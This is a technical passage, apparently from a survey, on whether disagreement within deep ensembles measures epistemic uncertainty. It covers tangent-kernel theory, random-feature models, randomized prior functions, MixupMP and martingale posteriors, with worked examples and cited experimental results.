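Whether the spread is a posterior variance depends on two kernels. The starting function of a very wide network is a Gaussian process with some kernel K, so the variance of the remainder is

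K(x, x) − 2q(x)K(X, x) + q(x)K(X, X)q(x)ᵀ.

Bayesian inference with this prior would use K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹ to carry corrections to x, and the expression would reduce to the Gaussian process variance. Gradient descent uses Θ in place of K. Lee and colleagues observed that the result is generally not a posterior unless one kernel is a multiple of the other. The kernels are multiples in the two-point example, where every weight starts with the same variance, so the ensemble matched the posterior exactly. In a network that trains all its layers, Θ equals K plus a contribution from the layers before the last one. Training only the last layer removes that contribution and restores the Bayesian interpretation, but the earlier layers then keep their initial weights.

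To see the size of the mismatch, suppose there is one training input and one new input. The starting function has variance 1 at each input and covariance 0.5 between them. The tangent kernel is 2 at each input and 1.3 between them, so q = 0.65.

| Quantity | Variance at the new input |
|---|---|
| Posterior with kernel K | 0.75 |
| Spread of an ensemble with all layers trained | 0.77 |
| Posterior with kernel Θ | 1.16 |

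The three values always come in this order, though some can be equal. The posterior with kernel K uses the values of q that minimize the remainder's variance, so training with other values cannot make that variance smaller. The posterior with kernel Θ includes variance from the earlier layers that is missing from the starting function. He and colleagues add this variance with an extra random function. Without it, the spread still shows where the data leave the function undetermined, but the size of the spread does not come from any prior the user chose.

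These results describe the lazy regime, in which individual weights stay close to their starting values. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) contrasts it with feature learning, in which weights move by an amount that does not vanish as the network widens. Many practical networks learn features, so their kernel changes during training and the formula is only a rough guide.

In networks of finite width, the kernel also varies between random starts. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the variance due to this kernel noise from the variance due to the random starting function. Removing either source leaves the variance from the other. As the width grows, the variance due to the starting function remains, while the contributions that involve kernel noise shrink in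 proportion to one over the width. They prove this for networks with one hidden layer, and ensembles of 100 deeper networks trained on subsets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

The two sources can also make uncertainty vary differently across inputs. In a small regression problem, the variance due to the starting function depended on the new input's distance from the data, while the variance due to kernel noise depended on the angle between them. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), a study of networks that physicists fit to the internal structure of the proton, also found that the overall size of the kernel varied less between random starts in wider networks.

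### Disagreement as the effect of extra width

Dern and colleagues interpret disagreement as sensitivity to model size. They study random-feature models, which resemble networks with one hidden layer whose inner weights are fixed at random values. Each ensemble member has its own D random features and trains only its last layer, starting from zero. They prove that averaging infinitely many members gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, provided each member has more features than there are training points and the features meet some mild conditions.

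This theorem implies that the variance at an input equals the expected squared change in the prediction when a randomly chosen ensemble member is replaced with the infinitely wide model. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and here the mean is the infinitely wide model's prediction.

When the features are Gaussian, the variance has an exact formula. For N training points, it is

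Gaussian process variance × yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y / (D − N − 1).

The factor yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y is the squared norm of the infinitely wide model's fit, and it grows when the training targets are large or hard to fit under the kernel. With six training points and 200 features, the divisor is 193. Disagreement then ranks inputs exactly as a Gaussian process would, and Dern and colleagues accept that disagreement has a Bayesian interpretation in this case.

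We can apply the formula to the two-point example with answers 1 at (1, 0, 0) and 2 at (0, 1, 0). Let each of the D features be a random combination ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ with standard normal coefficients. The squared norm of the fit is 1² + 2² = 5, and the Gaussian process variance at (0, 0, 1) is 1, so the ensemble's variance there is 5/(D − 3). With 103 features, the variance is 0.05. If the second answer were 200 instead of 2, the variance would be about 400. The answers affect the disagreement here, although they have no effect in infinitely wide networks with random starting functions.

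The proportionality fails for more realistic features. The formula requires that, after we remove the correlation between them, a feature's value at a new input is independent of its values at the training inputs. A ReLU feature depends on only as many random numbers as the input has dimensions, so a few of its values can determine all the others. For example, if the feature max(0, ωx) equals 3 at x = 1, it must equal 6 at x = 2. With six training points and 200 ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble's variance and the Gaussian process variance differed substantially across the inputs. They conclude that disagreement generally has no standard Bayesian or frequentist meaning.

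Their theory followed earlier experiments on trained networks. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with larger single networks using the Brier score, which sums the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome over all labels. The outcome is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. An ensemble improves on its members' average score by the variance of their predictions, summed over the labels. Suppose there are two labels, and two classifiers give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.5, and the improvement of 0.32 equals the summed variance.

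Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single wider network of about equal accuracy. For each test image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one of the smaller classifiers. The two improvements had correlations of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set on which classifiers make more mistakes. From this, they inferred that disagreement within the ensemble estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

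Part of this correlation arises because both improvements are measured against the same small classifier. Any better model will tend to show a large improvement on images where that classifier does badly. Abe and colleagues checked for this by comparing pairs of equally accurate ensembles and pairs of single models, and found correlations of about the same strength. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an ensemble improves predictions in much the same way as a wider network. Disagreement may still also reflect missing data, since both improvements could be largest where data are scarce.

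### Zero and random starting functions

If disagreement comes only from limited width, it should disappear in very wide networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits at several widths. As the networks grew wider, their mutual information fell, while accuracy stayed about the same. It fell on ordinary digits, on ambiguous ones and on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

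Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts as an internal ensemble because it averages over many units. Measured disagreement collapses in a similar way when one groups the members of an ensemble and compares the group averages. Suppose 24 independently trained networks make predictions with a variance of 1. If we divide them into two groups of 12, the variance of a group's average is 1/12 and the other 11/12 is within the groups, although the individual networks disagree as much as before. When Kirsch grouped 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers, mutual information between groups became steadily worse at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

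Kirsch tested whether single networks contain such hidden ensembles by searching one wide digit classifier for ten smaller networks. Their mutual information came close to that of ten separately trained networks. But the search rewarded the smaller networks for differing, so some of their disagreement may come from the search rather than from epistemic uncertainty about the input. Kirsch says the results are consistent with the internal-ensemble hypothesis but do not prove it.

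Kirsch also relates the collapse to neural tangent kernel theory, and remarks that all infinitely wide networks converge to the same function regardless of their random start. This is true only if every member starts from the same function, such as zero. With random starting functions, the remainder f₀(x) − q(x)f₀(X) persists at infinite width.

In the random-feature version of the two-point example, the variance at (0, 0, 1) is 5/(D − 3) if the last layer starts from zero. If the layer's weights instead start from independent standard normal values, the remainder of the starting function adds (D − 2)/D to this variance.

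| Number of features D | Variance at (0, 0, 1), zero starting function | Variance at (0, 0, 1), random starting functions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| 103 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 1,003 | 0.005 | 1.003 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 |

The variance falls with width in both columns, but it approaches zero in one and the posterior variance of 1 in the other. These different limits reconcile the theoretical results. Dern and colleagues start every ensemble member from zero, so the members disagree only because of their random features, and extra width removes that disagreement. The networks that He and colleagues consider are so wide that the kernel no longer varies, so they disagree only because of their random starting functions. The members of a deep ensemble of ordinary width disagree for both reasons.

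The table also shows why measuring a decline with width, as Kirsch did, does not show where it will end. Finding out would require comparing ensembles with and without the starting function at large widths. The theory for squared error also does not cover Kirsch's digit classifiers. In classification, training keeps increasing the scores, so a starting function of fixed size may matter less and less relative to them.

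The scale of the starting function sets the level at which the variance settles. If the last layer's weights start with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the limit in the right-hand column falls from 1 to 0.01. An ensemble whose members start with outputs near zero can therefore become very confident as its networks widen, even though the data provide no more information about (0, 0, 1).

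### Whether disagreement predicts error on familiar inputs

Disagreement might be useful without a clean theoretical meaning if it reliably predicted errors. Under squared error, the two have an exact relationship at each input:

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of their predictions.

If three members predict 3, 4 and 2 and the true value is 5, their squared errors are 4, 1 and 9, which average 4.67. The ensemble predicts 3, so its squared error is 4, and the variance of the three predictions accounts for the remaining 0.67. Large disagreement therefore guarantees that the members are wrong on average, but small disagreement does not guarantee that the ensemble is accurate, because the variance does not limit the ensemble's error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates networks that stand in for engineering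 simulations, gives the same warning about members that converge to highly correlated solutions.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) reports a case where ensemble members agree too much. A graph neural network makes predictions about connected objects, such as road junctions or the atoms in a molecule, by repeatedly combining information from neighbours. One of the paper's eight tasks was to predict traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. The loss in the table is the negative log of the probability density that a method gave to the true speed, so it penalises overconfidence as well as inaccuracy.

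| Method | Loss | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the road network | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant did but had a much worse loss, because its uncertainty was far too low. A single network underestimated the noise, and disagreement between five networks hardly corrected this. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at the measured points, whereas the Gaussian process's uncertainty increased away from them. The Gaussian process had an advantage on this task because it assumes nearby points have similar speeds, and speeds do vary smoothly along the roads.

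On the other tasks, the ensembles did better than a constant prediction but only slightly better than a single network. In classification, they raised the probability of the correct label by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image benchmarks. In regression, the gain was typically about 5%. Most of that gain came from more accurate predictions, not better uncertainty estimates, and using ten networks instead of five changed little. Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement between networks to the way they smooth information across neighbours, which pushes them all towards similar functions. The ensembles' largest gain, about 14%, came on a dataset where neighbours often differ.

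Kirsch obtained a more favourable but mixed result with image classifiers. Some pretrained networks average information from all parts of an image just before the final prediction. Removing this step gives a separate prediction for each part, up to 49 in one type of network. Kirsch then checked how accuracy changed when a classifier declined to answer on the images where these predictions disagreed most. In the type with up to 49 predictions, disagreement separated easy images from hard ones better than the original network's entropy did. After Kirsch adjusted the networks' confidence, this advantage remained only among the images with the least uncertainty. The result is evidence about disagreement within one network, where predictions differ because they come from different regions of the image rather than from different training seeds.

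These studies also show why an ensemble's accuracy is weak evidence for its uncertainty estimates. Averaging improves accuracy when the members make different mistakes. Hauptvogel and Igel point out that a Bayesian posterior has a different purpose, since it concentrates on a single model as the data grow, leaving less variety to average over. To weight the networks, they measure how often pairs of networks are wrong about the same example, which requires labelled examples that the networks have not seen. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, but it cannot reveal mistakes that all the members share.

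### Whether disagreement predicts error on shifted inputs

Inputs are shifted when they differ systematically from the training data. An ensemble's members have less in common to constrain them on such inputs, so one would expect them to disagree more. Abe and colleagues confirmed this for image classifiers, then tested whether disagreement adds information beyond the members' own uncertainty. They divided an ensemble's total uncertainty into the variance between members and the average uncertainty of the individual members. Among images with the same average individual uncertainty, the variance was almost the same for shifted and unshifted images. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with differences that were either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

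Disagreement therefore rose on shifted images because the individual classifiers had become less certain. Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference behaves differently in a simpler problem, where the posterior variance was higher on shifted inputs even with the noise held fixed. They therefore caution against treating ensemble members as posterior samples. Disagreement could still help predict errors, since both it and individual uncertainty could rise where errors are common, but the result suggests that someone who already has a good estimate of individual uncertainty gains little from also measuring disagreement.

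In a comparison of many single networks, accuracy on shifted images rose steadily with accuracy on familiar images. Ensembles were more accurate than their members on shifted images, but only by as much as this trend would predict from their higher accuracy on familiar images.

Disagreement does add information in one case from climate forecasting. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) uses deep ensembles to predict El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, in simulations of a changing climate. As ocean temperatures, ocean heat and winds moved away from those in the training data, disagreement reliably indicated growing forecast errors, while the networks' estimates of noise became less reliable.

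This difference from the image experiments is understandable, because disagreement adds little if each network already becomes less certain on unfamiliar inputs but can matter a great deal if the networks' own uncertainty estimates fail. The El Niño study also reports that ensembles gained more over single networks as the climate shifted. With squared error, that larger gain follows arithmetically from the growing disagreement, so it is not separate evidence.

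Other results under shift are less encouraging. On two of Vieira and colleagues' graph tasks with deliberately shifted test data, ensembles improved on a single network by as little as before or even less. In Kirsch's experiments with handwritten digits, mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images as the networks got wider, but it became slightly better at telling them apart. Detection depends only on how the inputs rank, so a measure can detect unfamiliar inputs well even when its values are much too small to estimate error. The improvement may not carry over to harder images. Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection became much worse in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

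Researchers can also produce disagreement deliberately, instead of relying on random seeds, by training a second network to agree with the first on familiar inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on shifted ones. If the second network can hardly disagree, the first network's error on the shifted inputs is probably small, provided the second network could learn the correct labelling. In the classification version of the two-point example, with "plus" at (1, 0, 0) and "minus" at (0, 1, 0), a second classifier could keep both training labels and still choose either label at (0, 0, 1). Training it to disagree would therefore show that the data don't determine the label there, even if every ordinary ensemble member started from zero.

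The method works only if training finds the greatest possible disagreement. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute for it. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that optimising the existing substitutes can miss the true maximum, so an estimate of the first network's error could be too low. They proposed a loss that avoids this flaw in theory and that estimated the maximum disagreement more accurately in their experiments.

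## Adding uncertainty through random prior functions and invented data

Practitioners usually choose a network's starting weights to make training work well, not to express beliefs about unseen inputs. As a result, the spread of a deep ensemble's predictions can be far too small. One fix is to add a random function to each network, and another is to train the networks on invented observations. Both require an assumption about what the data don't determine.

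### Prior functions

A prior function is a random function that is added to a network's output and stays fixed during training. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proposed it in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A system that learns by trial and error may receive no reward for a long time. An ensemble trained on those zero rewards, or on resamples of them, may predict zero reward everywhere, which gives the system no reason to try anything new.

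Their algorithm builds each ensemble member as follows:

1. Choose random starting weights for a trainable network f.
2. Perturb the training data by resampling them or adding random noise to the answers.
3. Draw a random function p, such as a second network with random weights.
4. Train f so that the sum f + p fits the perturbed data, while p stays fixed.
5. Use f + p for predictions.

At the training inputs, f learns to correct for p, so the members' predictions match there. Elsewhere, the training data do not constrain f to cancel p, so the predictions can still differ because the prior functions differ.

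In the two-point example with answers 1 at (1, 0, 0) and 2 at (0, 1, 0), let p(x) = ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃, with a, b and c drawn independently from N(0, 1). If the answers contain no noise and f starts from zero, training gives f the weights (1 − a, 2 − b, 0), so f + p has the weights (1, 2, c), an exact sample from the posterior. Without prior functions, every member that starts from zero would end with the weights (1, 2, 0).

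If the answers have noise of variance σ² and the prior variance is λ, the training loss becomes

Σ(ỹᵢ − p(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² + (σ²/λ)‖θ‖².

Here θ stands for the weights of f, and ỹᵢ is the observed answer plus fresh noise of variance σ². Osband and colleagues proved that for a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, the trained sum is again an exact posterior sample. With σ² = 0.25 and λ = 1, the first weight of the sum in the two-point example is 0.2a + 0.8ỹ₁. Its mean of 0.8 and variance of 0.2 match those of the exact posterior. The third weight is still c.

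Pulling the trained weights towards random starting weights gives the same result in a linear model, but Osband and colleagues found that prior functions worked much better in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest it is easier to impose a prior on a network's few outputs than on its many weights. Starting weights also affect how well training works, and a prior function lets the user choose the prior separately. This separation depends on the penalty on θ. Without it, if f starts from random weights with variance s², the variance at (0, 0, 1) is 1 + s² instead of 1.

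The exact result no longer holds for nonlinear networks, because the correction that f learns at the training inputs can also change its output elsewhere and cancel part of p there. In a very wide network trained on squared error without noise, the part of the prior function that remains at an input x is p(x) − q(x)p(X), where q(x) describes how corrections at the training inputs X affect the output at x. A prior function therefore adds little uncertainty if its values at new inputs are easy to predict from its values at X.

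The user must also choose the scale of p, which the fit does not reveal.

### An added function for very wide networks

The spread of a very wide ensemble is generally not a posterior variance, because the starting function has the kernel K while training carries corrections with the tangent kernel Θ. He and colleagues add a function that supplies the difference:

1. Draw starting weights θ₀ and a second, independent set of weights from the same distribution.
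2. Set the last layer of the second set to zero and call the result θ*.
3. Define δ(x) = J(x)θ*, where J(x) is the list of the output's sensitivities to the weights at θ₀.
4. Train the weights of f so that f + δ fits the data, while δ stays fixed.

Each sensitivity in J(x) gets a random multiplier, except those of the last layer. In an infinitely wide network, δ is therefore a Gaussian process with kernel Θ − K, independent of the starting function. Because the two are independent, their kernels add, and f + δ starts with kernel K + (Θ − K) = Θ, the same kernel that training uses. After training on squared error, f + δ is an exact sample from the noiseless Gaussian process posterior with kernel Θ.

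In the earlier example with one training input and one new input, the added function has covariance Θ − K. Its variance is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 at each input, and its covariance between the two inputs is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. With q = 0.65, the part of the added function that remains at the new input after training has variance 1 − 2(0.65)(0.8) + 0.65² = 0.3825. Adding this to the ordinary ensemble's variance of 0.7725 gives 1.155, the posterior variance under Θ.

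The added function widens the spread without changing the average prediction of an infinitely large ensemble. He and colleagues say there is no general rule for when a wider spread is better, because real models are always misspecified, but they expected it to help when test data differ from the training data. They trained on the first 700,000 flights in a 2008 record of flight delays and tested on blocks of 100,000 later flights. Their ensembles did slightly worse than deep ensembles when the test data differed little from the training data, but their performance declined less as the difference grew.

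They also trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and tested them on digits and on NotMNIST, a set of letter images. They counted every prediction on a letter as wrong. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, their method's error rate was more than 15 percentage points lower than that of deep ensembles or ordinary prior functions, while its error on digits alone was about 0.2 points higher. A similar test with CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers showed no clear difference between the methods, possibly because the theory covers only networks whose weights barely move during training.

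The classification tests also depended on a scale the researchers chose. They treated the labels as numerical targets and tuned the size of those targets relative to the random functions. They report that changing this scale can improve performance on familiar images while worsening it on unfamiliar ones, or the reverse.

### Predictions about several outcomes

Prior functions can improve an ensemble's uncertainty estimates without improving its predictions of single outcomes. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes marginal predictions, which give the probability of one outcome, from joint predictions, which give the probability of several outcomes together.

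In the earlier example, one pair of classifiers gave "plus" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other pair gave 0.5 twice. Both pairs make the same marginal prediction of 0.5. But the probability that two independent outcomes at this input are both "plus" is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41 under the first pair and 0.25 under the second. The table shows the average logarithmic loss for predicting two such outcomes together.

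| True probability of "plus" | Loss of the pair 0.9 and 0.1 (bits) | Loss of the pair 0.5 and 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.68 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.38 | 2 |

Disagreement between the two predictions lowers the joint loss if the true probability is unknown but close to one of them, and raises it if the outcome is noisy. This difference does not show up in accuracy or ordinary log loss.

Dwaracherla and colleagues first tested ensembles of 100 small networks on artificial two-class problems. They scored joint predictions of ten outcomes at a time, at inputs drawn repeatedly from two points. With 100-dimensional inputs, no ensemble made clearly better marginal predictions than a single network. An ordinary ensemble did make better joint predictions, and adding prior functions improved these much further. Prior functions also improved joint predictions on CIFAR-10, with training sets of 10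 to 50,000 images. The benefit was larger for smaller training sets, as one would expect if prior functions represent a lack of data.

They also tested whether perturbing the data helps once an ensemble has prior functions. In linear regression, this means adding fresh noise to each answer. The two-point example shows what happens without this noise. The table assumes a noise variance of 0.25 and fixes the penalty on θ at the value that gives the correct posterior mean.

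| Procedure | Variance at (1, 0, 0), observed | Variance at (0, 0, 1), unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.2 | 1 |
| Prior functions of variance 1, original answers | 0.04 | 1 |
| Prior functions of variance 5, original answers | 0.2 | 5 |
| Prior functions of variance 3.67, original answers | 0.15 | 3.67 |
| Prior functions of variance 1, noisy answers | 0.2 | 1 |

Without noisy answers, no single prior scale matches the exact posterior at both inputs. A scale of 3.67 comes closest, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that posterior.

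Dwaracherla and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. Let T be the number of observations and γᵢ the average signal-to-noise ratio along direction i of the input space, which is the prior variance of the signal divided by the noise variance. If an ensemble uses prior functions but no noisy answers, and its mean is correct, its expected divergence from the posterior is at least

½ Σ ln((1 + Tγ̄)/(1 + Tγᵢ)),

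where γ̄ is the average of the γᵢ. The bound is zero if all directions have the same ratio. In the two-point example, Tγᵢ is 4, 4 and 0 in the three directions, so the bound is 0.34 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Unequal ratios can arise because some inputs have noisier answers or because the data cover some directions better than others.

In classification, they perturbed the data by randomly leaving out examples for each ensemble member and giving the rest more weight. In the artificial problems, they switched a quarter of one class's labels to the other class, so that noise varied across inputs. With this noise, leaving out examples improved joint predictions but not marginal ones. On CIFAR-10, they gave 25% of the images in five classes random labels from the other five. With ten networks, adding prior functions alone hardly improved on an ordinary ensemble, but adding them and leaving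 out 10% or 25% of the examples clearly improved joint predictions.

With the original CIFAR-10 labels, leaving out examples gave no benefit beyond that of well-tuned prior functions, and leaving out half the examples made predictions worse. These results suggest that the tests by Nixon and colleagues were too narrow to rule out a benefit from resampling. The results do not contradict Wu and Williamson's argument, which does not cover omitted examples.

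### Invented images with mixed labels

Wu and Williamson propose a different repair, which they call MixupMP. Instead of forecasting exact repeats of the training images, it forecasts altered copies and mixtures of them. Each network trains as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and randomly crop or flip each one, keeping its label.
2. Make a second batch by mixing random pairs of these altered images. If λ is the share of the first image, the new image is λx + (1 − λ)x′ and its label is λy + (1 − λ)y′.
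3. Take a gradient step on the loss of the altered copies plus r times the loss of the mixtures.
4. Continue with new batches, new alterations and new mixtures until training ends.

If an image is 70% cat and 30% dog, its label gives cat a probability of 0.7 and dog 0.3. The share λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and a larger α produces more even mixtures. The ratio r sets how much the mixtures count relative to the copies. When r is 0, the method reduces to a deep ensemble with ordinary data augmentation, and when r is infinite, the networks train only on mixtures.

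The table shows results on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. All methods that mix images use α = 2.

| Method | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 log loss | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.1473 | 2.02% | 0.7816 | 4.78% |
| Deep ensemble of four | 0.1090 | 0.78% | 0.6413 | 3.14% |
| One MixupMP network, r = 1 | 0.1055 | 0.62% | 0.6582 | 1.13% |
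| Four MixupMP networks, r = 0.1 | 0.0969 | 0.46% | 0.6127 | 3.95% |
| Four MixupMP networks, r = 1 | 0.0845 | 1.67% | 0.5548 | 5.49% |
| Four networks trained only on mixtures | 0.1717 | 9.71% | 0.6768 | 13.30% |

Four MixupMP networks had a lower log loss than a deep ensemble on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a ratio of r = 1, accuracy also rose, from 96.8% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.3% to 86.0% on CIFAR-100. Calibration was better than the deep ensemble's on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.1, but worse on CIFAR-10 with r = 1 and on CIFAR-100 with either ratio.

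The method helped most on deliberately corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On these, the deep ensemble had 77.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 10.3%, while four MixupMP networks with r = 1 had 85.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 1.0%.

Much of the improvement requires only one network. A single MixupMP network had a slightly lower log loss on CIFAR-10 than the deep ensemble of four, and it was the best calibrated method in the table on CIFAR-100. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its log loss was 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the deep ensemble. There is no disagreement between networks when only one is used, so these gains must come from better predictions and more cautious probabilities.

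### Whether the invented data create disagreement

We can check whether MixupMP restores the uncertainty that Wu and Williamson find missing from deep ensembles by examining how the invented data differ between ensemble members. The calculations below are not in their paper.

Under the Dirichlet process forecast, simulated futures differ because each posterior sample has its own invented observations and data weights. MixupMP replaces the random weights with their averages and keeps drawing new mixtures throughout training, so every ensemble member trains on data from the same fixed distribution. If training continued indefinitely, all members would minimise the same average loss, and any lasting differences between them could come only from the random seed.

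In the two-point example, suppose each member also receives invented answers at (0, 0, 1), drawn from N(0, 1), and can learn a separate noise variance for each input. Under squared error, its prediction there is the weighted average of its invented answers. The noise variance it learns there is their weighted variance.

| Invented answers at (0, 0, 1) for each member | Variance between members | Average noise variance learned |
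|---|---|---|
| One answer, drawn once | 1 | 0 |
| Ten answers, equal weights | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Endless answers, random weights with concentration c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Endless answers, equal weights | 0 | 1 |

The total variance is 1 in every row, but averaging over an endless stream moves all of it from the epistemic part to the aleatoric part. The last row is the same for any starting weights, so the invented data also remove the spread that an ordinary ensemble with random starts would have at this input. In the third row, the random weights alone preserve a variance of 1/(c + 1), even though each member is trained on endlessly many answers.

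The same happens in classification. If each member is trained with one fixed invented label at (0, 0, 1), chosen as "plus" or "minus" with equal probability, about half the members become nearly certain of each label, and the mutual information approaches one bit. If every member's label is instead half "plus" and half "minus", each member predicts 0.5, so the total uncertainty is still one bit but the mutual information is zero.

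Wu and Williamson drop the random weights, arguing that they make little difference when a network separates its training data. But a network of fixed size generally cannot fit an endless stream of mixtures exactly, so the weights could matter in that case.

In the two-point example, MixupMP would not produce an image at (0, 0, 1), because mixing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives only inputs of the form (λ, 1 − λ, 0). With the labels "plus" and "minus", r = 1, α = 1 and no other alterations, the loss is lowest when the first two weights are about 4.25 and −4.25, and the third weight keeps its starting value. Every member then gives "plus" a probability of about 0.85 at (0.7, 0.3, 0), where an ordinary classifier trained to its limit would approach certainty. The mixed labels raise each member's own entropy between the training points, but any disagreement among members at (0, 0, 1) still comes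 from their starting weights.

The published scores fit this analysis. Averaging several networks lowers the log loss only where the networks assign different probabilities to the correct label. The table compares an average of four networks with a single network, using r = 1 and α = 2 for MixupMP.

| Test images | Fall in log loss from averaging ordinary networks | Fall in log loss from averaging MixupMP networks |
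|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.140 | 0.103 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.232 | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.318 | 0.212 |

Averaging helped MixupMP networks less than it helped ordinary networks in every case, which suggests that MixupMP networks disagree less with one another. This evidence is indirect because the benefit of averaging also depends on whether the networks disagree where they make mistakes. Wu and Williamson found that uncertainty rose as they corrupted the images more heavily, but they again measured total uncertainty, not disagreement.

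*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) restores the variation that MixupMP averages away. For each sampled network, it draws new invented points and data weights, and keeps them fixed while that network trains. In reinforcement learning, the method needs only one network, which trains on a new draw before each episode and then chooses the actions for the whole episode. It solved an exploration task with about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of 50 choices. This shows that the variation helps exploration, but not that the amount of variation is right.

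The paper's formula for the weights also contains a mistake. As the concentration approaches zero, the invented points should lose all their weight, but under the formula they keep an average of 1/(n + 1) of the total weight, where n is the number of real observations. The error is negligible in large datasets, but with two observations the average would be a third.

### Labels simulated by the network itself

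Some recent martingale posteriors for networks simulate new labels instead of new images. Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*. It starts from a trained network and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a training input at random.
2. Draw a label for it from the network's own predicted probabilities.
3. Take a small gradient step that makes this label more probable.

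The labels come from the network's own predictions, so the average step is zero and the weights change randomly without drifting. The steps shrink over time, so the weights settle. Repeating the process gives a set of networks.

Zhumekenov and colleagues produced 100 networks on handwritten digits, taking a million steps for each. They also tried versions that rescale each weight's steps using an estimate of how sensitive the predictions are to that weight.

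| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 98.77% | 0.12% | 0 |
| Plain steps | 98.77% | 0.11% | 0.0002 |
| Rescaled, estimated once | 98.37% | 60.5% | 1.88 |
| Rescaled, running estimate | 97.97% | 32.7% | 0.91 |
| Rescaled, periodically re-estimated | 98.63% | 5.8% | 0.17 |

With plain steps, the result was almost identical to the original network. This is expected when the simulated future contains only training inputs and the network is already confident about them. The sampled label is usually the one the network already predicts, so the gradient is tiny. In the two-point example, the simulated inputs always have a zero in the third position, so plain steps never change the third weight and add no spread at (0, 0, 1). The method therefore has the fault that Wu and Williamson identified in the Bayesian bootstrap, even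 though its labels can vary.

Rescaling gave far too much spread instead. Zhumekenov and colleagues suspect that treating each weight separately ignores important correlations between them. They also found that more than half of the estimated sensitivities were exactly zero, and dividing a gradient by a number close to zero can produce a very large step. In a smaller test with 20 weights, careful posterior sampling gave a mutual information of 0.0115 nats, while the versions of their method gave values from 0.0013 to 0.385. The amount of uncertainty therefore depended heavily on the rescaling, although the data were the same.

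In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) simulate labels at the unseen input itself. A prior-data fitted network is trained in advance on many artificial datasets, so it can predict the distribution of an outcome from a new table of data without further training. That distribution reflects both noise and lack of knowledge, so it does not directly show how uncertain the predicted average or median is.

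Their method draws an outcome at the chosen input from the network's prediction, shifts the predicted distribution slightly towards that outcome, and draws again. The shifts get smaller over the simulation. In their main experiments, 50 such draws form one simulated future, and 50 futures give a range for the quantity of interest. The network runs only once on the training data, so the procedure takes seconds.

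Nagler and Rügamer tested the method on eight real datasets by estimating the value below which 90% of outcomes fall. Their intervals should have contained the correct value 90% of the time. With a network called TabPFN, they did so 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 57% to 90% for an ordinary bootstrap. The correct values were unknown, so they used in their place predictions from the same kind of network given four times as much data. The test would therefore miss any error that both predictions share.

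The posterior depends strongly on the network's original prediction. Nagler and Rügamer proved that if two original predictions differ, the posteriors differ by about as much, apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Coverage fell when they artificially narrowed the original prediction and rose when they widened it.

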